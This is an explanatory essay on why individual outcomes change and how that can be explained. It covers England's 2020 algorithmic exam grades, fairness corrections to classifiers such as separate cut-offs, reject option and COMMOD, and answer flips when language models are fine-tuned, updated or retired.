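Ofqual told schools not to reveal the teachers' grades or rankings before results day. A pupil whose school revealed them afterwards could see whether the rule had changed her grade. Ben's school could tell him that he lost his A because he ranked second and the school's past results allowed only one. That would explain his grade almost completely without referring to any mistake he made or topic he didn't understand. His work affected the calculation only through his place in the ranking. With the same work, he might have ranked first in a weaker class, or kept his A at a school with better past results.

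A counterfactual explanation would not have helped him much. He would have got an A if he had ranked above Amira, but then she would have got the B.

The same problem limited appeals. Pupils could not challenge the grade or rank their teachers had given them. Ofqual's *Student guide to appeals and malpractice or maladministration complaints* (2020) gave two reasons: nobody was better placed than the teachers to judge, and a successful appeal would affect other pupils in the class. In a normal year, Ben could have asked for a review of his marked exam without risking Amira's grade.

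According to Ofqual's *Appeal arrangements for AS, A levels and GCSEs*, pupils could ask their school to check whether it had made an administrative error in submitting their grade or rank. They could appeal through the school if the exam board had not followed the process correctly, and schools could appeal if they believed something systemic had gone wrong. Pupils could also sit exams in the autumn (Ofqual, 2020). A pupil who suspected that a teacher had discriminated against her could complain of malpractice, but this did not count as an appeal (FE Week, *Exams 2020 Ofqual confirms final appeals process for GCSEs and A levels*, 2020). None of these routes suited Ben, because his teachers had ranked him honestly and his exam board had applied the rule correctly.

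### The withdrawal

Scotland had already abandoned its adjusted grades on 11 August, but the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, insisted that England would not follow. On 15 August, Ofqual published guidance on using mock exam results in appeals and withdrew it within hours, as Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests* recounts. Two days later, Ofqual announced that every pupil would get the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated grade.

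Ben and Chloe got their As back, and Amira kept hers. The boards could restore the grades quickly because they had both grades on file and no longer had to decide which downgrades were justified. The appeals process for the calculated grades was never needed. With the limit on As removed, restoring one pupil's grade did not lower a classmate's, whereas a kidney patient who receives extra waiting time can move ahead of another patient.

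The final grade matched the teachers' grade for 97.8% of entries. For the remaining 15,939 entries, the pupil kept the calculated grade because it was higher. The share of grades at A or better was 12.9 percentage points above 2019, so the boards had stopped holding grades to the same standard.

Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that the "fundamental mistake" was believing the public would ever accept calculated grades (Camden, *Ofqual fundamental mistake to believe algorithm grades would ever be acceptable*). The BBC reported that Boris Johnson, who was prime minister in 2020, told the Covid inquiry in 2025 that the algorithm had not worked. But it had largely done what his government asked, which was to keep national results close to those of earlier years.

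*An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) found that teachers' grades averaged about half a grade higher than the exam grades of 2018 and 2019. The researchers modelled each year's grades separately, using pupils' earlier results and background, their school and the subject, and looked for relationships that had changed in 2020. Most were similar to those in the exam years, although grades rose slightly more in independent schools and small classes. The researchers could not tell which pupils had received generous grades, because nobody had sat the exams.

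The withdrawal therefore brought back the differences between schools that Ofqual had tried to remove. Suppose a strict teacher gave a pupil a B for work that would have earned an A at a more generous school, and the rule also gave her a B. Her grade never changed, so she would not appear on any list of changed results. But after the withdrawal, she was competing for university places against many more pupils with As.

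## Classifiers altered to reduce bias, and whose predictions changed

Ofqual changed pupils' grades so that each school's results would match a target. Other organisations do something similar when a classifier, a model that sorts people into categories such as "approve" and "refuse", treats one group worse than another. They alter the classifier until the groups' results are close enough. A deployer that keeps the old classifier can list everyone whose result changed, but it is much harder to explain to someone on that list why her result was among those that changed.

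### Two targets for group fairness

Demographic parity requires a classifier to approve the same share of each group. A lender that approves 60% of men and 40% of women misses this target. Researchers often measure the gap with the p%-rule, which divides the lower approval rate by the higher one. The result for this lender is 40/60, or 67%, where 100% is parity.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) lists two faults in demographic parity, which would require a lender to approve the same percentage of each group. A lender could meet this requirement by approving creditworthy men and unqualified women. And if the groups repay at different rates, a lender that correctly predicted who would repay, and approved only them, would not meet it.

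They proposed equalized odds, which compares people with the same actual outcome:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}.$$

Here $\hat{Y}=1$ is an approval, $A$ is the person's group, and $Y$ is 1 if the person would repay. The lender must approve people who would repay at the same rate in every group (the true positive rate), and must also approve people who would default at the same rate in every group (the false positive rate). A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies only to people who would repay.

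### Separate cut-offs for each group

A lender can reach demographic parity by giving each group its own cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and a common cut-off approves the top 60 men and the top 40 women. Of the 20 men ranked 41st to 60th, 12 would repay. Of the 20 women in the same ranks, 8 would. If the people who would repay are spread evenly through those ranks, the lender has these options:

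| | Men approved | Women approved | Correct decisions about these 40 people | Whose result changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Common cut-off** | 60 | 40 | 24 | |
| **Raise the men's cut-off** | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 men lose |
| **Lower the women's cut-off** | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 women gain |
| **Move both halfway** | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 men lose, 10 women gain |

The common cut-off was the most accurate of the four. Once the lender requires parity, the other three tie for accuracy, although raising the men's cut-off and lowering the women's affect entirely different people. The fairness target created this multiplicity. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) gives another example in which adding a fairness constraint enlarges the set of equally good models.

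Equalized odds is harder to reach, because the groups have to match on two rates and a cut-off is only one number. Suppose a cut-off of 50 gives men a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%. The score predicts repayment better for women, and no single cut-off gives them the same two rates. A cut-off of 40 gives them rates of 90% and 40%, and a cut-off of 60 gives them 60% and 10%. Hardt and colleagues propose choosing between the two cut-offs at random. If a coin toss decides which one applies to each woman, the women's rates average 75% and 25%, the same as the men's.

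In general, with cut-offs $t_0$ and $t_1$ and a probability $p$, a person with score $r$ gets an approval with probability

$$\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } r < t_0 \\ p & \text{if } t_0 \le r < t_1 \\ 1 & \text{if } r \ge t_1. \end{cases}$$

The coin flip makes the lender's decisions about women less accurate by design, because equalized odds limits accuracy for every group to that of the group the score predicts worst.

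If the lender used to apply a cut-off of 50 to everybody, the correction changes the results of about half the women who score between 40 and 60. It rejects about half of those above 50 and approves about half of those below. Nothing in a woman's record determines which half she is in. The lender can still tell her exactly what happened if it stored the result of the toss. If it didn't, re-running the decision with a new toss will give a different result about half the time.

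Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, use real credit scores to show how crude the random draw can be. White applicants who scored 25 and 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the one with 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant who scored 24.5 had no chance. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant could get. Small and colleagues replace the constant probability with a curve that rises with the score, with almost no loss of accuracy or group fairness. The white applicant with 49.5 is then 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get the loan as the one with 25, depending on the curve. This is a clear improvement, but chance still decides between two people with the same score. Randomised post-processing remains a standard tool, according to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*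 (2026).

### Flipping predictions near the boundary

Another kind of post-processing, reject option classification, leaves confident predictions alone and overrides uncertain ones. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, justify it with a simple model of prejudice. A decision maker first scores each person on merit, then unconsciously adds or subtracts a fixed amount depending on the person's group. This bias can change the decision only for people whose merit is near the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5 and the bias is 0.05, a woman whose merit is 0.53 scores 0.48 and is refused, but a woman whose merit is 0.9 is still approved.

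The method has four steps:

1. The classifier estimates each person's probability of the favourable outcome.
2. The deployer chooses a band around the cut-off, such as 0.4 to 0.6.
3. Everyone outside the band keeps the original prediction.
4. Inside the band, members of the disadvantaged group get the favourable outcome and everybody else gets the unfavourable one.

A woman with a score of 0.42 gains an approval, and a man with a score of 0.58 loses one. With the same classifier and the same band, the method changes the same people's outcomes every time, and the lender can state the rule to each of them in a sentence. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, includes a version of the method.

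### How little the corrections overlap

Krco and colleagues tested whether bias corrections that do about equally well on fairness and accuracy also change predictions for the same people. In their method, FRAME, they trained a neural network purely for accuracy on each of five datasets, produced several corrected versions, and listed the people whose predictions each version changed. To measure the overlap, they divided the number of people who appeared on all the lists by the number who appeared on at least one.

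The datasets, all standard in fairness research, cover incomes above $50,000 (Adult), prestigious occupations (Dutch), reoffending (COMPAS), savings deposits (Bank) and missed payments (Credit). Krco and colleagues used separate cut-offs, the reject option and three methods that train a new model. Learning Fair Representations (LFR) first recodes the data to hide each person's group. Adversarial debiasing trains the classifier against a second model that predicts the group from the classifier's predictions. Exponentiated gradient reduction (EGR) adds the fairness target to training as a constraint.

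In every dataset, less than 9% of the people on at least one list were on all of them. In the Credit dataset, the share was less than 2% when the target was demographic parity.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. A person counts towards the overlap only if every method changed her prediction, so one unusual method can eliminate the overlap. On Credit, the reject option changed predictions for 0.4% of people and EGR for 18.4%, so the overlap could hardly have exceeded 2.3% even if EGR had changed the prediction of everyone affected by the reject option. EGR was also not really an equally good correction, because it was clearly less accurate than the other methods on most of the datasets. On Adult, its accuracy was 77%, compared with 82% to 83% for the others.

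The approval rates make the same point without this problem. On Adult, these are the shares of men and women for whom each model predicted a high income:

| | Men | Women | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 27.9% | 8.8% | 84.5% |
| **LFR** | 17.4% | 17.9% | 81.7% |
| **Adversarial debiasing** | 14.5% | 14.1% | 83.2% |
| **Reject option** | 9.3% | 8.8% | 82.3% |

If a lender approved people based on this prediction, LFR would double the approval rate for women. The reject option would leave women's approvals unchanged and reject about two-thirds of the men who were previously approved. The method Kamiran and colleagues describe should also have raised predictions for women near the cut-off, so Krco and colleagues' version apparently only lowered men's predictions. All three corrected models come close to parity, and their accuracies are within 1.5 percentage points of each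 other.

### Ten runs of the same correction

Krco and colleagues also repeated each correction ten times, with demographic parity as the target. The table shows the percentage of people whose prediction changed in an average run, followed by the percentage whose prediction changed in all ten.

| | Reject option | Separate cut-offs | Adversarial debiasing | LFR | EGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult** | 11.2 / 11.2 | 8.6 / 8.5 | 11.6 / 4.2 | 11.7 / 2.4 | 18.9 / 0.1 |
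| **Bank** | 1.7 / 1.7 | 3.8 / 2.7 | 8.2 / 1.2 | 8.8 / 7.3 | 9.4 / 0.2 |
| **COMPAS** | 13.6 / 13.6 | 16.0 / 13.5 | 16.5 / 1.5 | 24.5 / 3.3 | 31.1 / 29.7 |
| **Credit** | 0.4 / 0.4 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 7.4 / 3.1 | 6.7 / 4.2 | 18.4 / <0.1 |
| **Dutch** | 47.7 / 47.7 | 18.2 / 17.3 | 20.7 / 13.0 | 25.8 / 4.6 | 27.4 / <0.1 |

The reject option is deterministic, so the share of predictions it changes in an average run always equals the share it changes in all ten. Separate cut-offs were nearly as stable on most datasets. They were less stable when the target was equalized odds, presumably because of the random draw. On Adult, for example, 4.6% of predictions changed in an average run, but 1.6% changed in all ten. The methods that train a new model mostly changed predictions for different people from run to run, with exceptions such as EGR on COMPAS and LFR on Bank.

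The 47.7% figure for the reject option on the Dutch dataset is probably a misprint. Krco and colleagues report elsewhere that the method left women's approval rate on that dataset unchanged and cut men's from 65.3% to 30.7%. Since the method can only lower men's results, it can't have changed the results of more than 35% of people. They also say in the text that the largest change by any method was 31%.

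Requiring a change in all ten runs is a demanding standard, because someone whose prediction changed in nine runs counts as unstable. If everyone a method could affect had a 90% chance of a changed prediction in each run, only 39% of the people changed in an average run would be changed in all ten. Adversarial debiasing comes close to that on Adult, at 36%, but its figure on COMPAS is 9%, which suggests much more disagreement between runs. A COMPAS defendant whose prediction changed could not assume that a second run of the same software would have changed it too.

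Fairness corrections can also make a model's predictions more arbitrary. In an experiment with photographs of faces, *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) found that equally accurate models disagreed more about people in every racial group after the cut-offs were adjusted to equalise accuracy between the groups.

### "Because of the bias"

Suppose a lender corrects its model with adversarial debiasing, and a man who would have got a loan under the old model doesn't get one. The lender can run his record through both models, so it can truthfully tell him that the correction changed his result. But comparing the two results doesn't support telling him that this happened because the old model was biased in his favour.

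The extra claim is most plausible under Kamiran and colleagues' model of prejudice, in which a fixed bias changes the decisions for people near the cut-off. But the lender doesn't know the size of the bias. If it is 0.03 and the lender overrides everyone between 0.4 and 0.6, a man who scored 0.58 loses his approval, although he would have scored 0.55 without the bias and still been approved. Krco and colleagues found that most methods tended to change predictions for people near the cut-off. This shows that those predictions were easy to change, but not that prejudice had put those people near the cut-off.

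A lender that looks only at scores, groups and repayments may be unable to tell a man who loses his approval whether his old score included an undeserved bonus. Hardt and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations in which scores, groups and repayments have exactly the same statistical pattern. In one, the score adds a bonus for belonging to the favoured group, or for a stand-in such as the language a person speaks at home. In the other, the score measures wealth, which determines how likely people are to repay and is higher on average in the favoured group. The same correction applies in both, shifting everyone's score by an amount that depends on their group. In the first situation, the correction removes the man's undeserved bonus. In the second, he is as likely to repay as his old score suggested, and the correction makes up for a difference in wealth between the groups.

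Some changes go in the wrong direction. On Adult, more than 37% of EGR's changes and 15% of LFR's either took a favourable prediction from a woman or gave one to a man. Krco and colleagues suggest that many of these were side effects of keeping the model accurate. A deployer could truthfully tell a woman who lost a favourable prediction this way that the correction changed her result, but it would be absurd to give the old model's bias against women as the reason.

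The correction can also favour the wrong group. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied software that predicts which students are likely to drop out, so that advisers can contact them. Colleges often buy this software from a vendor and can adjust only the model's outputs. McConvey and colleagues tried six such adjustments on a research model, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. Two favoured groups that were already better off, because the code used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. The college could compare the lists of flagged students before and after an adjustment. A struggling student who dropped off the list would otherwise have no reason to ask about the change, since nobody contacts students who are not on it.

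A deployer could try to choose whose predictions to change for reasons specific to each person. Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, object that common post-processing methods penalise randomly selected members of the advantaged group. They propose using each person's Shapley values instead. In their example, two people both score 0.9, but race contributed 0.3 to the first person's score and 0.1 to the second's, while income contributed 0.1 and 0.3. The method lowers the first person's score. The deployer could then tell that person that race had added 0.3 to their score, a reason that applies less to the other person. But this works best when the model uses race directly. If race affects the score only through stand-ins such as an address, its Shapley value is zero and the method can't use it to rank people.

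### Does it matter what other corrections would have done?

A lender might reply that these alternatives are irrelevant, because the old model would have approved this man and the one new model it deployed refused him.

The lender is right about whether the change affected the applicant. Even if he would have been approved under nine out of ten possible corrections, the lender used the tenth, and he was denied the loan because of it. Multiplicity doesn't make the result of a paired re-run any less certain.

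The reply doesn't explain why he was the one who lost his loan. Suppose the lender trained ten corrected models that performed equally well, deployed the fourth, and found that he would have lost his loan under three of the ten. All ten models were responses to the same bias, so the bias can't explain why he lost his loan and a similar man kept his. That happened because the lender picked the fourth model. The comparison with a lottery supports the man's complaint, because people who enter a lottery know that chance will decide.

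The reply also assumes that the lender's decisions come from one fixed model. If the lender chooses randomly between two cut-offs, the model alone doesn't determine the result, so the facts include the random choice. And if the lender repeats the correction every quarter, the man could lose an approval in March and regain it in June with no change in his finances.

The lender could give him a fuller answer by running his record through all ten models: "Our previous model would have approved you. We changed it to reduce a gap between men and women. Three of the ten corrections we tested would have refused you, including the one we chose." *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) recommends combining many models and abstaining from a prediction when they disagree too much about a person. A lender that abstained would need another way to decide, such as a loan officer, but it would not be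 presenting an arbitrary choice of model as a judgement about the applicant.

### Limiting the number of changes

A deployer can also build the comparison with the old model into the correction. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, look for the most accurate model that is fair enough and changes few predictions:

$$\max_g \; \text{accuracy}(g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{fairness}(g) \ge \tau, \quad P\bigl(g(x) \neq f(x)\bigr) \le p.$$

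Here $f$ is the old model and $g$ is the new one. If $p$ is 0, the two must make the same predictions. If $p$ is 1, there is no limit on changes, and the problem is the usual one in fairness research.

The cap can affect who is made worse off. Suppose the lender that approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women may change only ten decisions. Approving ten more women raises the p%-rule from 67% to 83%, refusing ten more men raises it to 80%, and changing five of each raises it to 82%. The first option is best, and nobody loses an approval. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that when the cap is too tight to reach parity, the best p%-rule always comes from making all the changes in one direction. Their proof doesn't take accuracy into account, though, so a lender might still prefer a mixture.

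Their algorithm, COMMOD, keeps the old model and multiplies its output by a factor $r(x)$ that depends on the person's record:

$$g(x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x)\, f_{\text{logit}}(x)\bigr).$$

The logit is the old model's probability on a scale where approvals are positive and refusals are negative, and $\sigma$ converts the result back to a probability. If the old model gave someone a 70% chance of repaying, a factor of 1 leaves it unchanged, 0.5 reduces it to 60%, and −0.5 reduces it to 40%, which means a refusal. A prediction flips only when the factor is negative.

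Training minimises the average over all the people in the data of

$$L_{\text{accuracy}} - \lambda_1 L_{\text{guess}} + \lambda_2\,\bigl(r(x)-1\bigr)^2 + \lambda_3 L_{\text{concepts}}.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises predictions that reveal the person's group to a rival model trained at the same time. The third keeps the factor close to 1, so that most people's scores change little. The fourth keeps the factor easy to interpret. COMMOD calculates the factor from a few "concepts", each a weighted sum of a small number of items in the record, and the fourth term penalises long or overlapping sums. The weights $\lambda$ set the balance between the four terms. COMMOD uses people's groups during training but not when it makes a decision, which is useful where the law bars a lender from considering race or sex.

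Di Gennaro and colleagues tested COMMOD on COMPAS and on data about law students. It changed fewer predictions than competing methods at similar levels of accuracy and fairness, although the difference was small when they sought only a little more fairness. Short decision trees, which sort people with a few yes-or-no questions, were also better at identifying whose predictions would change under COMMOD than under the competing methods.

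In one COMPAS example, COMMOD changed 8% of predictions. The p%-rule rose from 60% to 78%, just short of the "80% rule" in the legal literature. Accuracy fell from 66% to 62%, a considerable loss for a model that was already not very accurate. The algorithm replaces the strict cap on changed predictions with a penalty, so a deployer that wants to change at most 5% of predictions has to try different settings and count the changes.

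A deployer using COMMOD could give people a more specific reason than the old model's bias. It could calculate a person's factor, show that it was negative, and list the items in their record that made it negative. But the experiments only measure how many predictions change and how easy the changes are to describe. They don't test whether a second training run would change the same people's predictions. Even a readable rule can be hard to defend. In the COMPAS example, one of the two concepts made changes more likely for older people. If a court told a 60-year-old defendant that this was why his prediction had got worse, it would also give him grounds to complain of age discrimination.

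## Language models after fine-tuning or a version update, and which answers changed

A lender can keep a retired credit classifier on a laptop and run it again in seconds. Large language models, which generate text one word or word fragment (a token) at a time, cost far more to run, and many deployers rent them from a provider that can replace or withdraw them. These deployers would like to know which cases a new version changed without running both versions.

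### Right before, wrong after

Most research on this problem concerns negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give an example from a set of school maths problems. A dance teacher gives five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. Qwen2.5 counted 33 classes and correctly calculated weekly earnings of $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, counted only one class per weekday, or 13 in all, and answered $2,925. Qwen3 was still more accurate than Qwen2.5 on the full set.

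Average accuracy can hide many such cases. Sheng and Lu tested the old and new versions in five updates on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They report the negative flips. The gains below are approximate because they are inferred from the change in accuracy.

| Update | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
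| **Qwen2.5 to 3** | 365 | 428 | +2.1 |
| **Llama 3 to 3.1** | 277 | 259 | −0.6 |
| **Mistral 0.2 to 0.3** | 234 | 288 | +1.8 |
| **Qwen2 to 2.5** | 274 | 520 | +8.2 |
| **Gemma 1.1 to 2** | 217 | 643 | +14.2 |

In the Qwen2.5 update, about 793 answers changed between right and wrong for a net gain of about 63.

A negative flip requires a right answer, and decisions about people often don't have one that anybody can check. If the old version recommends approving a loan and the new one recommends refusing it, the applicant's outcome has changed, but the lender never finds out whether she would have repaid. Both versions can also be wrong in different ways. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader count that adds these cases to the negative flips, because people may have learned to cope with the old version's mistakes. A count of negative flips alone would miss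 a patient whose record went to one wrong clinic under the old version and goes to another under the new one, even though her outcome changed.

### Signals that might predict a negative flip

Sheng and Lu tested whether a deployer could identify the negative flips from the models' behaviour on each case. They examined the five updates in the table and, separately, the much larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. All the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and publicly available weights. The six benchmarks were MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple choice), GSM8K and MATH (maths), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming). Each model always output its most probable next token, which removed deliberate randomness from the answers.

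| Signal | What it measures | Needs the old version? |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidence** | The probability the model gives its chosen option, or the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer | No |
| **Margin** | The gap between the scores of the top two options | No |
| **Attention entropy** | How widely the model spreads its attention over the text of the question | No |
| **Output divergence** | The distance between the two versions' probabilities for the possible options or next tokens | Yes |
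| **Likelihood drift** | How much more probable one version finds a given answer than the other version does | Yes |
| **Representation drift** | The angle between the two versions' internal states on the same text | Yes |

To calculate likelihood drift, Sheng and Lu have both versions score the same fixed text. For the new version's answer $y_{\text{new}}$, the drift is

$$\Delta = \text{NLL}_{\text{old}}(y_{\text{new}}) - \text{NLL}_{\text{new}}(y_{\text{new}}),$$

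where NLL is the negative log-probability per token, so a higher value means a less expected text. If it is 0.9 under the old version and 0.2 under the new one, the drift is 0.7, and the new version finds each token about twice as probable on average.

Sheng and Lu's added-value test checks whether a signal helps predict negative flips beyond what the new version's confidence already reveals. They start with a simple statistical model that uses only that confidence, then add one other signal and check whether predictions improve on cases not used for fitting. They measure this with the AUROC, the probability that the statistical model ranks a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

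This table covers the five main updates. The third column gives the change in AUROC from adding likelihood drift, measured on the new version's answer. It doesn't apply to the multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Confidence alone | Change from adding likelihood drift | Updates where it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU-Pro** | 0.82 to 0.85 | | |
| **GPQA** | 0.65 to 0.74 | | |
| **GSM8K** | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 | 2 of 5 |
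| **MATH** | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 | 4 of 5 |
| **HumanEval** | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 | 3 of 5 |
| **MBPP** | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 | 4 of 5 |

Confidence worked best on multiple choice and was usually enough on the easier maths problems. Likelihood drift and output divergence helped more often on harder maths and on code, perhaps because a program can read fluently and still fail because of one line. No signal worked across all tasks and updates. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, representation drift gave the largest gain on MATH (0.135), but it was unavailable for two of the five updates because the versions' internal states had different sizes. Combining signals rarely beat the best single one. The programming results are uncertain because HumanEval produced only 10 to 17 negative flips per update.

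On MMLU-Pro, negative flips were largely questions that were hard for the old version, and its low confidence identified them with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.64, which is close to guessing.

### Predictions without an answer key

The test above uses only questions the old version got right, and a deployer usually doesn't know which those are. When Sheng and Lu repeated the analysis on all questions, the AUROC of the new version's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong. The AUROC of likelihood drift sometimes fell less. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, it fell from 0.80 to 0.76 on HumanEval, but from 0.75 to 0.63 on MBPP.

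Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old version, in three combinations of update and benchmark. In the best one, Gemma on HumanEval, this repaired five of the 17 negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, it lost at least as many of the new version's correct answers as it repaired. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a deployer would probably do worse.

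The larger difficulty for someone asking whether an update changed her result is that half of these signals need the old version. A deployer that can run the old version on her case to measure likelihood drift can compare the two answers instead. Output divergence is close to a paired re-run. Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old version got right, it identified negative flips with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00, because any change from a right answer must be to a wrong one.

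Signals that need only the new version could save a deployer from running the old version too, but they were weak without an answer key. Sheng and Lu didn't test how well confidence predicts whether an answer changes at all, which an applicant would want to know. They also switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode and didn't test changes to a deployer's standing instructions, so their results may not apply to models that reason at length or to systems whose instructions have changed.

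### Training an update to cause fewer flips

Echterhoff and colleagues tried to prevent negative flips instead of predicting them. In their setting, a deployer adapts a general model to one task by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and has to train a new one when the provider releases a new general model. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong.

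Their method, MUSCLE, trains the new adapter further with both old and new adapted models as teachers. For each token in the training text, it minimises

$$m_i\,\text{KL}(\text{old}_i \,\|\, c_i) + (1-m_i)\,\text{KL}(\text{new}_i \,\|\, c_i).$$

Here $c_i$ is the prediction of the model in training, and KL measures how far that prediction is from a teacher's. The switch $m_i$ is 1 if the model in training gets the token wrong and 0 otherwise. The model therefore learns from the old version on tokens it gets wrong and from the new version on all others.

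On HellaSwag, MUSCLE cut negative flips in the Llama update from 10.3% to 6.1%, a reduction of about 40%. Some of this reduction came from fewer errors overall, since accuracy also rose to 79.5%, but total errors fell by only about 24%. The benefit was much smaller when the new model was far better than the old one. In the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, negative flips on the same test increased slightly.

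A deployer that used MUSCLE would change fewer people's outcomes, but it would still need a paired re-run to identify them. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that the new model may inherit the old one's biases. If a lender updates its model partly to stop it from treating one group unfairly, keeping the old answers could defeat that purpose.

### Fine-tuned models that read loan files

Fine-tuning can change individual results even when nobody intends it to. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake et al., 2025) studies language models that classify tabular records, such as loan files. Software turns each table row into sentences such as "The age is 42", and the deployer then fine-tunes the model on a few labelled examples, between 64 and 512 in the paper's tests.

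One study fine-tuned the language model T0 40 times on each of six datasets, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. The resulting models had similar accuracy, within two percentage points. On German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, average accuracy was 71% to 72%, and 17% to 23% of applicants got conflicting predictions from at least two of the 40 models.

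That figure grows with the number of models, but a lender that repeats its fine-tuning only swaps one model for another. The average pair of the 40 models disagreed on 6% to 7% of the German Credit applicants. A lender with 1,000 such applicants could change 60 to 70 predictions just by repeating the fine-tuning with another seed. More training examples didn't reliably reduce the disagreement. As the number of examples rose from 64 to 512, the share of conflicting predictions fell from 19% to 8% on a dataset about cars but rose from 6% to 18% on one about heart disease.

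Hamman and colleagues propose a stability score that a deployer can calculate from a single model. The software makes small random changes to the numbers that represent a person's record inside the model, creating $k$ artificial neighbours. The score is

$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \bigl|f(x) - f(x_i)\bigr|,$$

where $f(x)$ is the probability the model gives its prediction for the real record and $f(x_i)$ is the probability for a neighbour. Suppose the model gives two applicants a 90% probability of repaying. One has four neighbours at 92%, 88%, 92% and 88%, so her score is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. The other has neighbours at 90%, 90%, 50% and 50%, so his score is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. The model is equally confident about both, but another fine-tuning run is more likely to change his result.

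On the Adult income data, the score had a correlation of 0.96 with how often pairs of models disagreed about a person, compared with 0.62 for the model's confidence. On German Credit, the dataset closest to a lender's problem, the score did slightly worse than confidence, at 0.54 against 0.57. On Adult, training one model and scoring every test record took about 24 minutes, compared with 456 minutes for training 100 models.

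The mathematical guarantee behind the score is weak at the settings they used. It concerns the average probability that fine-tuned models give the same prediction. For margins $\varepsilon$ above a minimum that a deployer can't calculate, this average is at least $S - \varepsilon$ with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-k\varepsilon^2/32}.$$

With the 30 neighbours used in the experiments and a margin of 0.3, the guarantee comes to only 8%. Reaching 95% would take more than 1,000 neighbours. The guarantee also doesn't cover large changes to the training data, which a real update may involve. A lender can use the score to identify applicants whose results are fragile, but not to establish that a particular update changed a result.

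*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) again uses variation around a person's record, together with the margin among a group of models. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examines the same problem in medicine, where equally good models can assign one patient different levels of risk, and finds that making models more accurate reduces it. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tests Reconcile, an algorithm that adjusts disagreeing models until their predictions are almost identical. Bringing two models into agreement about an applicant changes at least one model's prediction for her, so a lender that reconciled a model already in use would have another change to trace.

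### When the provider retires the old version

A deployer that downloads a model's weights can keep the old version for as long as it likes, but one whose software sends requests to a provider's model through an application programming interface (API) can use the old version only until the provider retires it.

OpenAI classes its models as active, deprecated or shut down, and emails affected customers. A deprecated model works until its shutdown date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists six months' notice for a group of audio models, from 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. It warns customers on cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them.

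These periods are short compared with the time in which people may question a decision. *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a shutdown date of 11 December 2026 for the version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025. Suppose an American lender used that version in deciding to refuse an applicant in September 2025. Regulation B would generally require the lender to keep her application until October 2027, ten months after the model's shutdown date.

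Fine-tuning a rented model doesn't give the deployer a permanent copy. A user in *Deprecation notice*, another thread on the forum, pointed out that customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano were due to be shut off within three months, even though customers could still train new ones. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models. Anthropic might therefore be able to re-run them later, but customers can't do so themselves through the usual API.

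The lender can still compare the versions for people it assessed before the switch, because it has the old results on file and can run the new version on their stored records. If someone applies after the old version is shut down, the lender can only estimate what that version would have decided. It can run both versions side by side, as it can with scorecards, only until the shutdown.

### Changes that nobody announces

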